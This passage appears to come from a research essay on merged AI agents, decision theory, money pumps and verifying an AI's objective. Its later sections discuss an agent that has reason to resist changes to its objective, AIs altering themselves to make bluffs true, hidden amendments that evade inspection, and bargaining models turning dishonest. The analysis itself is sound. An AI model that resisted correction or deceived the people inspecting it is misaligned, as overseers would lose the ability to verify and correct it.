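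Some violations of independence do not justify looking back. In Allais's pair of choices, suppose people learn before choosing that the winning ticket is not one of the 66 for which both options give the same prize. In both versions, they then choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500. Somebody who wants to avoid ending up with nothing can take the certain sum each time, and the risk they have already survived gives them no reason to do otherwise. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore keep consequentialism and give up reduction. They think such people should plan to take the certain sum in both versions, even if they would gamble in the second when choosing before they learn anything.

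### What people do

People don't always behave like Machina's mother. Naecker and co-authors ran an experiment in which one of twenty lottery tickets, ten red and ten blue, would win a cash prize. Household A already held all the red tickets, through no effort of its own, and participants decided who should get the blue ones. Most gave them all to household B, which evened out the chances. The participants then learned that the winning ticket was blue and could change their minds. They tended to divide the blue tickets equally between the households.

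This amounts to giving Benjamin his second toss. Household A wins whenever the ticket is red and half the time when it is blue, so its chance of winning is 3/4. But Household B had no agreement to appeal to, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat the winner of a toss that both sides accepted.

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a direct test of which principle people violate. The experiment concerned ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Rotterdam, 157 participants bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200. Among the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. A correct bet won €10.

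Participants first chose which colour to bet on if the card was odd and which to bet on if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 cards, whatever the unknown proportions. Betting on red both times wins on 66. The blue and yellow plan is therefore slightly better, and its odds are just as certain.

They then learned whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. Suppose it was odd. Blue now has unknown odds, while red wins on 33 cards out of 100. A participant who dislikes unknown odds and looks only at what can still happen should switch to red, while one who sticks to the original plan should stay with blue.

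| Attitude to unknown odds | Participants | Violated dynamic consistency | Violated consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 51 | 47% | 26% |
| Neutral | 66 | 21% | 21% |
| All, including seeking and mixed | 157 | 34% | 27% |

People who disliked unknown odds were nearly twice as likely to abandon their plan as to violate consequentialism. The pattern is clearer among the 22 of them who had chosen the blue-and-yellow plan or its reverse, of whom 17 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan.

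The overall figures probably overstate how consistent people are. Many participants chose red both times at the start, giving up an expected 5 cents, and then had no reason to switch. If these choices don't count as evidence of consistency, the share of ambiguity-averse participants who were dynamically consistent falls from 53 to 17.6 per cent. An earlier experiment, in which people only imagined receiving the information, found a share of 14.5 per cent.

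Participants also didn't know they would get to choose again, so the results can't separate people who would have planned around their later choice from people who simply changed their minds. On Bradley and Stefánsson's view, switching to red may be reasonable, because the odds on blue have become unknown and keeping to the plan preserves nothing of value. The experiment is better evidence that people often drop plans than that they would cheat the winner of a fair toss.

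### Leaving the objective alone

Resolute choice commits an agent only to the plan that was best for it, and that plan may be to cheat. If Bob cares only about cake and Alice will comply whatever he does, his best plan is to fight if he loses, and a resolute Bob will carry it out. An agent's builders may therefore need to give it an unusual objective even if it sticks to its plans.

If Alice can instead predict what Bob will do, and will comply only if he will, planning to comply is worth 0.5 to Bob and planning to fight 0.3. A resolute Bob therefore complies even after he loses, and an updateless Bob reasons the same way. A sophisticated Bob expects that he would fight after losing. Alice can predict this too, so they get 0.3 each. An agent with a large enough built-in penalty for breaking promises complies whether or not Alice can predict its behaviour.

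Updateless choice isn't enough to make a merged agent with equal weights choose fairly either, because a small delivery cost can still determine which policy it adopts. The agent needs a reason to prefer the fair policy before it can benefit from sticking to it.

Another objection is that resolute choice is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) has a chapter on the case against it, and Elliott Thornley summarised the central dilemma in a discussion of the 2026 forum post *On The Independence Axiom*. When the time comes to act, a resolute agent may act against its preferences, which seems irrational. Or it may have changed its preferences to fit the plan, but then it can't use resolute choice to defend its earlier ones.

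This is a serious problem for someone defending a person's original preferences. It matters much less to Alice and Bob, who don't need to defend Bob's preference for fighting. They want to change what the agent prefers after the toss. Another commenter observed that an agent that looks only ahead would sometimes choose to become one that doesn't. For example, a traveller stranded in the desert may get a lift only from a driver who can tell whether the traveller will pay on reaching town. Before the journey, the traveller would gladly become someone who pays.

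The post's reply to Thornley is that an agent can care from the start about the whole course of events and never change that preference, so that it neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. That seems right, and it also describes an event-conditional agent. But such an agent follows its plan because of what it wants, so the reply doesn't show that an agent with ordinary preferences could rationally follow such a plan.

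### Whether updateless choice violates independence

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can drop independence without becoming vulnerable to money pumps, as long as they keep to their plans. It draws on a 2022 comment by Garrabrant, who objected that every argument for utility theory assumes that after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently." An updateless agent still cares about those worlds, so the post concludes that such agents may violate independence without being worse off.

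One commenter disagreed, arguing that an updateless agent may appear to violate independence if you look at a single action in isolation, but that it still obeys independence because it chooses between policies instead of individual actions and can rank those policies by expected utility. Another commenter noted that the original 2009 account of updateless decision theory used expected utility to handle uncertainty about mathematics, though only as a placeholder.

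Each side is right about some updateless agents. An agent that ranks policies by the expected value of a fixed utility function over histories obeys independence at the level of policies, but Garrabrant's couple violate it. They compare two complete policies, "California, else Atlanta" and "California, else Boston", before they learn anything, and their ranking of these policies conflicts with their ranking of Atlanta and Boston on their own. The violation comes from multiplying expected utilities, and updateless choice only lets them act on the resulting ranking.

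### An objective or an old policy

An agent with a history-dependent utility function can look just like one that follows an old policy. As Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function. If the policy covers every case, no observation could distinguish the two descriptions.

In practice, builders would write something shorter than a complete policy, and then the differences between event-conditional and updateless agents matter. One difference is whether the agent has a reason to rig the coin. When lost icing makes the cake worth only 0.9 to Bob, an event-conditional agent without a correction does. An updateless agent using the product rule scores a fair toss at 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and certain heads at 1 × 0 = 0, so it leaves the coin alone and would make some effort to keep it fair.

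The agents also need to remember different things. An event-conditional agent acting for the couple only needs to know whether the job offer came. An updateless agent that recomputes its policy needs to know how likely the offer seemed at the start, because the right fallback depends on that chance. If it has lost that estimate and can't reconstruct it, it can't work out where to go.

The differences are largest in cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the policy is "on heads, drive the cake to 12 Mill Lane", and Alice moves house. An agent that follows the instruction literally leaves the cake at her old address, while one whose objective is for Alice to have the cake looks for her new address. But if Alice develops a nut allergy, the second agent still brings her a cake she can't eat.

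An updateless agent could instead ask which rule the parties would have chosen if they had thought of allergies. Suppose each party has a 10 per cent chance of developing an allergy after the toss, which would make the cake worthless to them, and they never both develop one. If the winner always gets the cake, each party's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If a winner with an allergy has to pass the cake on, each party's expected utility is 0.5. Both would have chosen the second rule, so the agent gives the cake to Bob.

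This works only if the agent can say how likely an allergy would have seemed to people who never considered it. There may be no correct answer, and different answers can favour different parties. Hammond calls a decision tree "enlivened" when it gains branches missing from the original model, and thinks agents should be able to depart from their plans in such cases. The 2022 paper leaves the theory of how to do so to later work.

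## Exploitation by outsiders

An agent that makes a plan and later abandons it can lose money to anyone who charges it for both steps. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

### A penny before the news and a penny after

Suppose Garrabrant's couple reapply the product rule whenever they learn something. Their current plan is to move to California if Bob gets the job and Boston if he doesn't. A trader offers to change the fallback to Atlanta for a penny. With the illustrative utilities, this raises the product from 0.294 to 0.3116, so they pay. Then Bob doesn't get the job. Boston now scores 0.27 and Atlanta 0.07, so they pay a second penny to change back. They end up in Boston, as originally planned, but two pennies poorer. If Bob had got the job, they would have gone to California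 one penny poorer, so they lose money either way.

*The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a similar money pump. A game has a 34 per cent chance of continuing after a die roll. If it continues, the player receives $24,000 with a switch set to A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 with it set to B. People with the preferences that Allais described choose B before the roll, but want A's certain $24,000 once the game has continued. If the switch starts at A, they pay a penny to move it to B and, if the game continues, another to move it back.

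A reader of that post replied that people who know they will switch back have no reason to pay the first penny. However, Gustafsson describes a pump that works on people who look ahead. In this version, the couple starts with Atlanta as the fallback. The trader says that if the job falls through, they will be able to swap Atlanta for Boston, unless they pay a penny now to make the trader go away. They know they would accept the swap, and they now prefer Atlanta as the fallback, so they pay, although they could have kept the Atlanta plan for free by refusing both offers. This is a counterexample to the claim in *On The Independence Axiom* that people who plan around their future choices are immune to money pumps.

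The trader could take up to about 0.015 in utility from each spouse before the spouses would prefer the Boston fallback. In practice the losses might be smaller. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, points out that competition between traders would push the amount they could extract towards zero, and that victims can walk away once they notice. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, adds that an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences and control something it wants. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. A merged agent is less protected, because Alice and Bob need to be able to inspect its objective, and outsiders may then learn it too.

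### The same offers to an event-conditional agent

Now suppose the couple has an agent that uses Bob's utilities from the table if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. The agent values "California, else Atlanta" at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 and "California, else Boston" at 0.8. We assume that a penny always matters to the agent, but very little.

| Offer | Couple who re-evaluate | Event-conditional agent |
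|---|---|---|
| Before the news, a penny to change the fallback from Boston to Atlanta | Pay | Pays, gaining 0.06 |
| After the bad news, a penny to change back to Boston | Pay | Refuses, since Boston is worth 0 and Atlanta 0.3 |
| Before the news, a penny to stop a later offer of Boston | Pay, if they look ahead | Refuses, since it would turn the later offer down anyway |

The agent pays the first penny but gets a fallback that it will still want after hearing the news, so it never pays a second penny to undo the change.

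No other series of trades can give this agent a sure loss. It only accepts trades that don't lower its expected utility. News can raise or lower its expected utility, but on average leaves it the same. So its final utility, averaged over all the ways the news could turn out, can't be lower than its expected utility at the start. If the agent lost in every case, that average would be lower. *Money pumping* proves a closely related result for any agent that satisfies independence. If such an agent swaps one lottery for a better one, at least one result of the new lottery's draw must leave it better off. After that result, the trader can't get it back to its starting point with trades it would accept.

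One could object that the agent escapes exploitation only because its builders described outcomes in such fine detail. Gustafsson considers this kind of escape and finds it irrational to care, for its own sake, about sticking to a plan or avoiding money pumps. The original reasons for a plan may no longer apply, and money already lost is gone. But he accepts the mother's preference in Machina's example, because a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly. An agreement between two people seems closer to the mother's case, since it gives the winner a claim that a private plan doesn't.

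### What the pumps assume

Gustafsson's argument against violating independence assumes consequentialism, which he calls decision-tree separability. A couple who go to Atlanta because they had a chance of going to California reject this assumption, and neither money pump works on them.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly objects that someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions can consider all the coming trades, choose an outcome in which they have not been pumped, and stick to that plan. The title overstates the point, because Gustafsson's pumps also work on agents that remember everything and look ahead, as long as they treat the past as irrelevant to the choice.

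Elliott Thornley has objected more broadly to the claim that theorems force competent agents to maximise expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about avoidable losses, and the money-pump arguments that are about them rest on disputable assumptions about how the agent will choose later. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and would still have none if the egg came with a dollar less. It might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. But it need not make the second swap. It can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and this rule will never require it to act against its preferences.

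This reply works better for agents with incomplete preferences than for the couple. If the couple re-evaluate after the bad news, they strictly prefer Boston, so they can refuse it only by acting against that preference, which raises the dispute about resolute choice again. Bales also suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences succeeds when the aim is to predict how an AI will behave.

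If Thornley is right, immunity to money pumps gives builders little reason to prefer an event-conditional objective to an old policy that the agent reliably follows, because the agent would refuse the penny under either. Builders can still use money pumps to identify designs to avoid.

### Forgotten events and drifting weights

An event-conditional agent is immune to exploitation only while it knows which event occurred. Suppose the coin landed heads and the cake agent holds a slip entitling Alice to the cake. The agent then forgets the result and considers heads and tails equally likely. Slips for Alice and Bob now seem equally good, so it accepts a penny from a trader to swap Alice's slip for Bob's. The trader then shows it a photograph of the coin. A slip for Bob is worth 0 after heads, so the agent will pay up to 1 to get Alice's slip back. The same trick works in reverse after tails,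 so a trader who knows the result can profit either way.

The agent could protect itself by reasoning that it would have obtained Alice's slip only after heads. Otherwise it needs a reliable record. An outsider can also money-pump an updateless agent that recalculates the couple's policy, if the agent misremembers the odds. If it remembers the chance of a job offer as 30 per cent instead of 80, it will conclude that Boston was always the fallback and pay the second penny.

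Agents that mix old and new weights are open to a different money pump. For example, after Alice won the bet on the cake's colour, the robot's weights were 0.9 for her and 0.1 for Bob, and it moves them a tenth of the way back towards equality each period. The cake is due in twenty periods, and the current order is to halve it. Under today's weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so the robot pays a penny to change the order. By the delivery date, Alice's weight has fallen to about 0.55. Giving her the whole cake then scores only about 16.5, while halving it still scores 20, so the robot pays again to restore the original order.

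If the robot looks ahead, it won't pay to make a change that it will later undo. But if the order already gives Alice the whole cake, the robot will pay up to 7, measured on its present utility scale, to stop itself from changing the order later.

This pump stops when the weights settle. Pitis's N-step commitment, which resets the weights every N periods, lets the trader start again after each reset. In the work-and-play example, the agent pays in advance to work in the first period after the reset, then pays again to play when that period arrives. The resets that protect later generations from the first planner's wishes therefore also let outsiders exploit the agent. An agent whose weights follow the original plan exactly doesn't have this problem, because its ranking of the remaining plans never reverses.

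### When everyone expects less

Re-evaluation can hurt the parties even if no trader exploits them. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows this for ex-ante prioritarianism, a rule that gives priority to people who are worse off. The rule takes each person's expected well-being, applies a function that rises ever more slowly, and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, the rule ranks options in the same order as the couple's product rule.

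In a numerical version of Gustafsson's example, the merged agent chooses after a fair coin toss. It can leave Alice and Bob with 1 each, or give one of them 1.6 and the other 0.5, with the coin determining who gets more. The product rule, applied after the toss, selects the equal option because 1 × 1 is more than 1.6 × 0.5. But if the agent always took the unequal option, each party would expect (1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05 before the toss, so the rule gives both of them less in expectation than they could have had. An outsider who could force the agent to choose the unequal option could charge each of them almost 0.05 for doing so.

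This violates a sequential version of the Pareto principle, under which a series of choices is unacceptable if another feasible series would give everybody a higher expectation. Gustafsson's proof covers every form of prioritarianism that obeys consequentialism. It doesn't directly cover an objective that switches to the toss winner's utility, but such an objective can violate the same principle. Each party's expectation before the toss is:

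| Objective | Unequal option favours the toss winner | Unequal option favours the toss loser |
|---|---|---|
| Product rule, applied after the toss | 1 | 1 |
| Switch to the toss winner's utility | 1.05 | 1 |
| Fixed equal weights | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In the last column, the switch makes the agent protect the winner from a loss of 0.5, even though the loser would gain 0.6. Before knowing who would win, both parties would have preferred the agent to accept that loss, since either of them could win. An event-conditional agent can therefore be immune to money pumps and still follow a plan that is worse for everyone it serves. If the parties agree about the odds, fixed positive weights always satisfy the principle, because any plan that is better for everybody also has a higher weighted sum.

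Gustafsson accepts that an agent can avoid the violation by judging every plan from one privileged moment, but objects that any such moment is arbitrary. For Alice and Bob, the moment they signed is a natural choice. Gustafsson also objects that such an agent will sometimes knowingly favour the better-off person. That matters to someone who wants to give priority to the worse off, but two parties who signed up for a lottery have already accepted this possibility.

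### Refusing a good trade

A sure loss leaves an agent with less than it could have kept. An agent can also miss a gain by keeping what it has and turning down something better. After the job falls through, the couple's agent refuses to pay a penny to move to Boston. If its table lists only the three cities, it also refuses the deal in which Bob pays Alice 0.6 to move there, even though each spouse would have gained 0.2.

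This matters less with the cake than with a decision about where they both live, because Alice can swap the cake with Bob after delivery but can't resell the decision.

The builders could give the agent Alice's full utility function, including the value of payments, so that it accepts Bob's 0.6. But after a complete switch, the agent would ignore Bob's losses. If it also controlled his piano, it would sell the piano to a dealer who offered Alice a penny. This wouldn't be a money pump, because the agent would gain a penny by its own standards. To prevent such sales, the agreement has to limit the switch to the matter in dispute or keep giving some weight to the loser's utility.

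### Attacks on the trigger

People seldom lose money because their preferences have the wrong structure. Bales notes that fraudsters rely on false information, and other exploiters on threats or economic power, so an agent that satisfies every axiom can still be exploited. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider an AI that changes its own utility function so that it can make promises or resist blackmail. That function would have to be at least partly observable to others, and how they chose to treat the AI would influence the function. Alice and Bob can trust the agent because they can see its utility function, but outsiders who see it also learn which event to attack.

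An outsider may cause the event that the agent's objective depends on. A Californian landlord who wants tenants could pay a friend to offer Bob a job that lasts a week. Bob has then received an offer, so the agent takes the couple to California, which is the right choice by its own objective. Similarly, the bonus that stops an agent from rigging a coin gives it no reason to stop a neighbour from rigging it.

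Forgery works even when the agent suspects it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour who has bet on Alice has replaced the photograph of the coin with one showing heads. The agent opens the envelope and sees heads. The chance that the coin really landed tails is 0.05/0.55, or about 9 per cent, so the agent gives Alice the cake. It would do the same even if forgery were almost certain, because tails would still be no more likely than heads. Bob's chance of getting the cake falls from 50 to 45 per cent. The agent still has a reason to check the coin. Before it opens the envelope, its expected utility is 0.95 if it relies on the photograph and 1 if it can inspect the coin, so it would give up as much as 0.05 in utility for an inspection.

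An agent with a built-in penalty K for breaking promises can be exploited by people who get it to make promises. Suppose a stranger hides a cake tin, then gets the agent to promise to bring it on Friday, giving nothing in return. When the agent can't find the tin, the stranger offers to release it from the promise for a fee, and the agent will pay anything up to K. The stranger gains only a little if K is 0.4, but can take everything the agent controls if K is a million.

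Outsiders can also wait until the agent has no alternative. Say Bob's agent has promised to take the cake across a river to Alice by Friday. On Monday it could use a bridge, or pay the ferryman 0.05. By Friday the bridge has closed, and the ferryman asks for 0.35. K is 0.4, so the agent pays. The most the ferryman can demand rises with K, which is another reason to set K only a little above the 0.3 that Bob could gain by fighting.

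### What the defences cost

The builders can design the agent so that a promise binds it only if it received something in return and nobody threatened or deceived it. This would cancel the promise about the cake tin, but also an honest promise to do somebody a favour. It also gives Bob's agent a reason to find fault with any promise it regrets. If the rule wrongly frees the loser in one toss out of ten, and a freed loser fights, each party's expectation falls from 0.5 to 0.48. If the loser's agent can always find an excuse, each party's expectation falls back to 0.3. So somebody other than the agent has to judge whether the promise was valid, and both parties have to trust that judge.

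The agent could also allow beneficial trades after the toss by accepting any change that both Alice and Bob approve. This would permit the move to Boston with a payment of 0.6, but Alice and Bob would have to bargain again. If Alice needs Bob's approval even for changes that don't affect him, he can demand payment for it.

An expiry date limits how long anybody can use a promise against the agent. If the promise about the tin lapses on Saturday, the stranger has only a day to sell a release. But a loser can also exploit the date. Bob gains 0.3 if he can delay the delivery until the agreement lapses and then fight. The builders could pause the countdown during delays that Bob causes, if someone can tell who caused them. A limit on what the agent will pay to keep a promise protects it from the ferryman, but leaves Alice without her cake whenever keeping the promise would cost more than the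 limit even without extortion.

Better proof of the event makes forgery harder. If two photographs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being fake, the chance that both are fake is 1 per cent. But if the agent acts only when the photographs agree, someone who can tamper with just one can block the delivery. Tossing the coin again after a disagreement doesn't solve this, because a neighbour who spoils a photograph whenever the first toss lands tails gives Alice a second chance and raises her overall chance from 1/2 to 3/4.

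Requiring proof of the job offer would not stop the landlord, because the offer was real. The couple would have to define the event more narrowly, for instance as an offer of at least a year's work at a stated salary. The agent would then ignore the offer from the landlord's friend, but it would also keep the couple from moving to California if a genuine employer offered Bob eleven months of work.

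## Whether the parties can rely on the changed objective

Every design so far assumes that the agent has the objective the parties agreed on. Before Alice and Bob can rely on that, four things have to be true:

- The builders really installed the agreed objective.
- Each party could check this before signing.
- Nobody can alter the objective afterwards.
- The agent controls enough to carry out the result.

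Here is what can happen to the fair toss for the cake when one of these is missing:

| What is missing | What happens | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Alice's engineer builds an agent that always serves her, and fools Bob's inspector | 1 | 0 |
| Verification | The agent is sound, but Bob suspects a trick and won't sign | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Protection from changes | Alice keeps a password and uses it after tails | 1 | 0 |
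| Control | The loser can still fight for the cake on the old terms, and does | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Doubt alone can prevent a sound agreement. If Bob thinks the agent is genuine with probability q, and expects to gain nothing from a rigged one, signing is worth 0.5q to him. He signs only if q is at least 0.6, so an honest Alice also loses when she can't prove her honesty.

Control doesn't always have to be complete. In Fearon's model of fighting, the agent only has to cut Bob's chance of winning to 20 per cent, but in Powell's it has to remove that chance altogether.

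The agent is less likely to alter itself than to be altered by whoever holds the password. After the coin lands tails, the agent wants Bob to have the cake, and an altered version might not give it to him, so the agent has a reason to resist changes.

### Building the agent together

Tim Freeman suggested that one AI could prove to another what program it runs by agreeing to be replaced. Both AIs watch a new machine being built and check that it runs the stated program. The old AI then hands over everything it owns to the new machine and shuts down. Dai called this secure joint construction and pointed out that two AIs could use the same technology to merge. Dai thought that watching a new agent being built should be much easier than verifying what an existing one is running.

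A sceptic asked for a model simple enough to program, and Dai sketched one. In it, a construction service takes a program from each party and builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each party then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine. Dai applied the model to a prisoner's dilemma, but it also works for the cake example. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program: "If both have transferred, toss the coin and serve the winner. If only one has, fight for that one."

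| | Alice transfers | Alice doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob transfers** | 0.5 each | 0.3 each |
| **Bob doesn't** | 0.3 each | 0.3 each |

Neither Bob nor Alice can lose by transferring, so neither has to worry about who goes first, as long as the machine fights as well as its owner would have.

Dai admitted to assuming that the necessary technology would exist. Some assets, such as rights and duties towards outsiders, are hard to hand over, and a party might only pretend to shut down. One critic with business experience reported that almost every deal involved some cheating, with a new trick each time. The scheme also covers only enforcement, so the parties still have to bargain over which program to submit.

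Agents that can't merge might instead each adopt the same combined objective, with a trusted third party checking that they do. Dai suspected that this process would stall once only two groups that each share an objective were left, since no one else could act as the third party.

Separate agents could also read each other's programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare this to one company reading another's bylaws. The designers then play a game in which each chooses a program knowing that the other side's program can read it. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither designer would gain by changing theirs alone. For the cake, Alice and Bob could each submit "comply after losing if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise fight". Each then expects 0.5. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program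 fights when it loses, and he expects at most 0.3. But the programs must match exactly, so a single stray comma in one of them makes the loser fight even if they are otherwise the same.

### Objectives that nobody can read

Ngo objected that joint construction solves the problem only if the program contains an explicit utility function. If the program is a neural network that nobody can interpret, Alice and Bob can watch every step of its construction and still not know whether its objective depends on how the coin landed. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* makes the same point by comparing AIs that read each other's code without much better interpretability tools to humans who try to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

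Repeating the construction is difficult too. With ordinary software, Bob could compile the published source code and compare the result with the program Alice is running. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that large language models lack this reproducible link between source and finished system. Reconstructing a model requires the code, data, weights, training settings, software tools and hardware configuration. Joint monitoring partly avoids this problem because Bob watches the original build and doesn't need to repeat it, but he has to watch the entire process.

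Zero-knowledge proofs can help with a different part of the problem. They can show that a particular computation took place without revealing its private details. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), producing such proofs for an AI model's outputs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and real-time proofs for the largest models look increasingly plausible. With such a proof, Bob could confirm that the agent handling the cake is still the one he inspected. He would also have to work out from the inspection what the agent wants.

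Dai had two replies to doubts about readable objectives. First, AIs may not need to write their utility functions down. They could find the parts of their networks that encode them, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai conceded that they would probably still have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. Second, AIs whose objectives separate cleanly from the rest of the system could merge with each other, and so would outcompete other AIs. This gives AIs a reason to become readable, but doesn't show that they can do so without becoming less capable.

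Even if the parties can rely on the changed objective, the result may not be good. Dai worried that humans, and AIs that serve them, would rush to simplify their goals in order to join a winning coalition before they understood what those goals should be. Ngo saw a precedent in countries that united through royal marriages. The interests of whole countries were too messy to merge, so the more easily merged interests of two royal families stood in for everybody else's. Ngo was still fairly hopeful, partly because most existing agents don't want simpler goals and therefore share a reason to limit this kind of competition.

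### Lying about what you want

Even a perfectly verified agent pursues the utilities the parties give it, and both parties have reasons to lie about those utilities before signing. Language models fine-tuned to make money in bargaining games get better deals but also become more dishonest.

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) shows how one party can gain from a change in the other's utility function. In its example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. With utilities of t for the country and 1 − t for the Union, and 0 for both if they fail to agree, Nash's solution sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country's utility is √t instead, the tariff falls to 1/3. A utility function that flattens out like this makes a party risk-averse, and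 Nash's solution always gives a party more when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

The same numbers apply to the sliceable cake, where a share x is really worth √x to whoever gets it. Suppose that without a deal neither gets any. If both are honest, they get half each. If Bob reports that a share x is worth x to him, the rule picks Alice's share to maximise √x(1 − x), which gives her 1/3 and him 2/3. Their true utilities are then:

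| | Alice reports √x | Alice reports x |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob reports √x** | Bob 0.71, Alice 0.71 | Bob 0.58, Alice 0.82 |
| **Bob reports x** | Bob 0.82, Alice 0.58 | Bob 0.71, Alice 0.71 |

Alice and Bob each do better by lying, whatever the other does. If both lie and the rule halves the cake, the lies cancel out in the division, but they still affect the merged agent, which Alice and Bob build from the same reports. With equal weights and reported utilities of x and 1 − x, every division has the same total utility, so a slightly shorter delivery route is enough to make the merged agent give the whole cake to one of them. They now need a coin to settle a problem that would have been easy with honest reports.

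With the indivisible cake, Bob can lie about how well he would do in a fight. If he claims 0.5 instead of 0.3 and Alice believes him, Nash's solution gives him a 60 per cent chance of winning the toss. If both claim 0.55, no lottery satisfies them both, so they fight.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, treats reporting utilities as a game in which each side's move is the utility function it declares. A cleverer rule for choosing the outcome doesn't remove the temptation to lie. Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that if a rule always picks a Pareto-optimal result and treats symmetrical parties equally, someone can sometimes gain by lying. In one case from the proof, the players can have 0.95 each, or either can have 1 while the other gets nothing. If both are honest, they take 0.95 each. If the second player instead claims that the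 shared option is worth only 0.4, the result that is equal by the reported numbers is a lottery with a 20/31 chance of the shared option and an 11/31 chance of the liar's favourite. The lottery's true value to the liar is about 0.97, more than the 0.95 from honesty.

*Lying in negotiations* makes the stronger claim that if Bob knows Alice's utility function and she is honest, he can get any result the rule would choose for some utility function, by claiming to have that function. With the sliceable cake, he could claim that 99 per cent of it is worth 1 to him and that any smaller share is far worse than no deal. Nash's solution would then give him 99 per cent, since Alice still prefers 1 per cent to nothing.

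Flipping a coin and letting the winner decide everything resists lying, because nobody gains by misreporting a choice they will make themselves. *Lying in negotiations* suggests that only variants of this procedure resist lying. The toss for the indivisible cake is one of them, which counts in its favour. But when the parties can slice the cake, both would do better by halving it.

### Becoming the person you pretended to be

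Inspecting the agents exposes lies, but it may make things worse, because an agent can change itself to make its lie true. Ngo imagined an AI that demands more cake and claims to get very angry without it. The claim is a bluff at first, but the AI then uses joint construction to replace itself with a version that really does get angry, so inspecting it confirms the claim.

For example, Bob could replace his agent with one that enjoys fighting and truly values a fight at 0.5. Nash's solution would then give the new agent a 60 per cent chance of the cake. Bob still cares only about cake, so he is pleased with the change.

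One proposal is to bargain using the original utilities. Alice would treat a modified agent as if it still had its old objective, and a newly built agent as if it had its creator's. Bob's agent would then get a fair coin however much it enjoys fighting. Dai suggested recovering the original utilities from historical records, including how each AI was trained. Ngo doubted that this would work between equals, because an AI smart enough to detect deception would be facing one smart enough to deceive. An AI's early behaviour may not help either, since a sincere change of aim looks much like learning to hide a bad one.

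Ngo added that if the parties could discover each other's real utilities, they wouldn't need joint construction. That seems wrong, because Alice knows exactly what Bob wants and still needs something to hold him to the toss.

A more serious difficulty is that Alice has to stick to the proposal even when another offer would leave her better off. If Bob's agent values a fight at 0.6, it will refuse a fair coin and fight, which leaves Alice with 0.3. She could get 0.35 by offering it a 65 per cent chance. The proposal deters Bob only if he expects her not to make that offer.

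### Sending a delegate

People used this tactic long before anyone could edit an agent's objective. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a negotiator can gain by sending a delegate whose instructions are hard to change, or whose incentives differ from the negotiator's. A driver's threat to sue after an accident may be empty, but an insurance company has to think of its reputation in later cases, so its threat is easier to believe.

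Delegates can also help both sides. Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed in 1991 that if everyone can see the delegates' contracts, delegation can produce Pareto-optimal results that the principals couldn't reach by playing for themselves. Suppose Alice and Bob each pay a delegate to comply after losing the toss if the other delegate's contract requires the same, and to fight if it doesn't. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.5, and neither gains by openly changing their own delegate's contract.

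The result weakens when contracts can be secretly amended. Bob can show Alice this contract and secretly promise his delegate a larger bonus for fighting. Alice's delegate can't react to an amendment it doesn't see, so Bob's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Alice has the same temptation, and if both give in, they are back at 0.3. If each foresees this, the public contracts reassure neither of them. An advantage of artificial delegates is that their builders can let others inspect them, but an inspection would find the secret bonus only if it covered the whole objective.

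### Racing to commit

If an agent can prove its program to others, it may want to be the first to do so. Suppose Bob's agent proves that it will fight unless it gets a 69 per cent chance of the cake. Alice can accept and expect 0.31, or refuse and expect 0.3, so she accepts. She would have liked to do the same to him:

| | Alice commits to 69% | Alice waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob commits to 69%** | 0.3 each | Bob 0.69, Alice 0.31 |
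| **Bob waits** | Bob 0.31, Alice 0.69 | 0.5 each |

Each agent gains by committing first, but if both commit at once, they fight. This is called a commitment race. It gives an agent a reason to commit before it has thought much, and even to avoid learning what the other has done, since knowing might make it back down.

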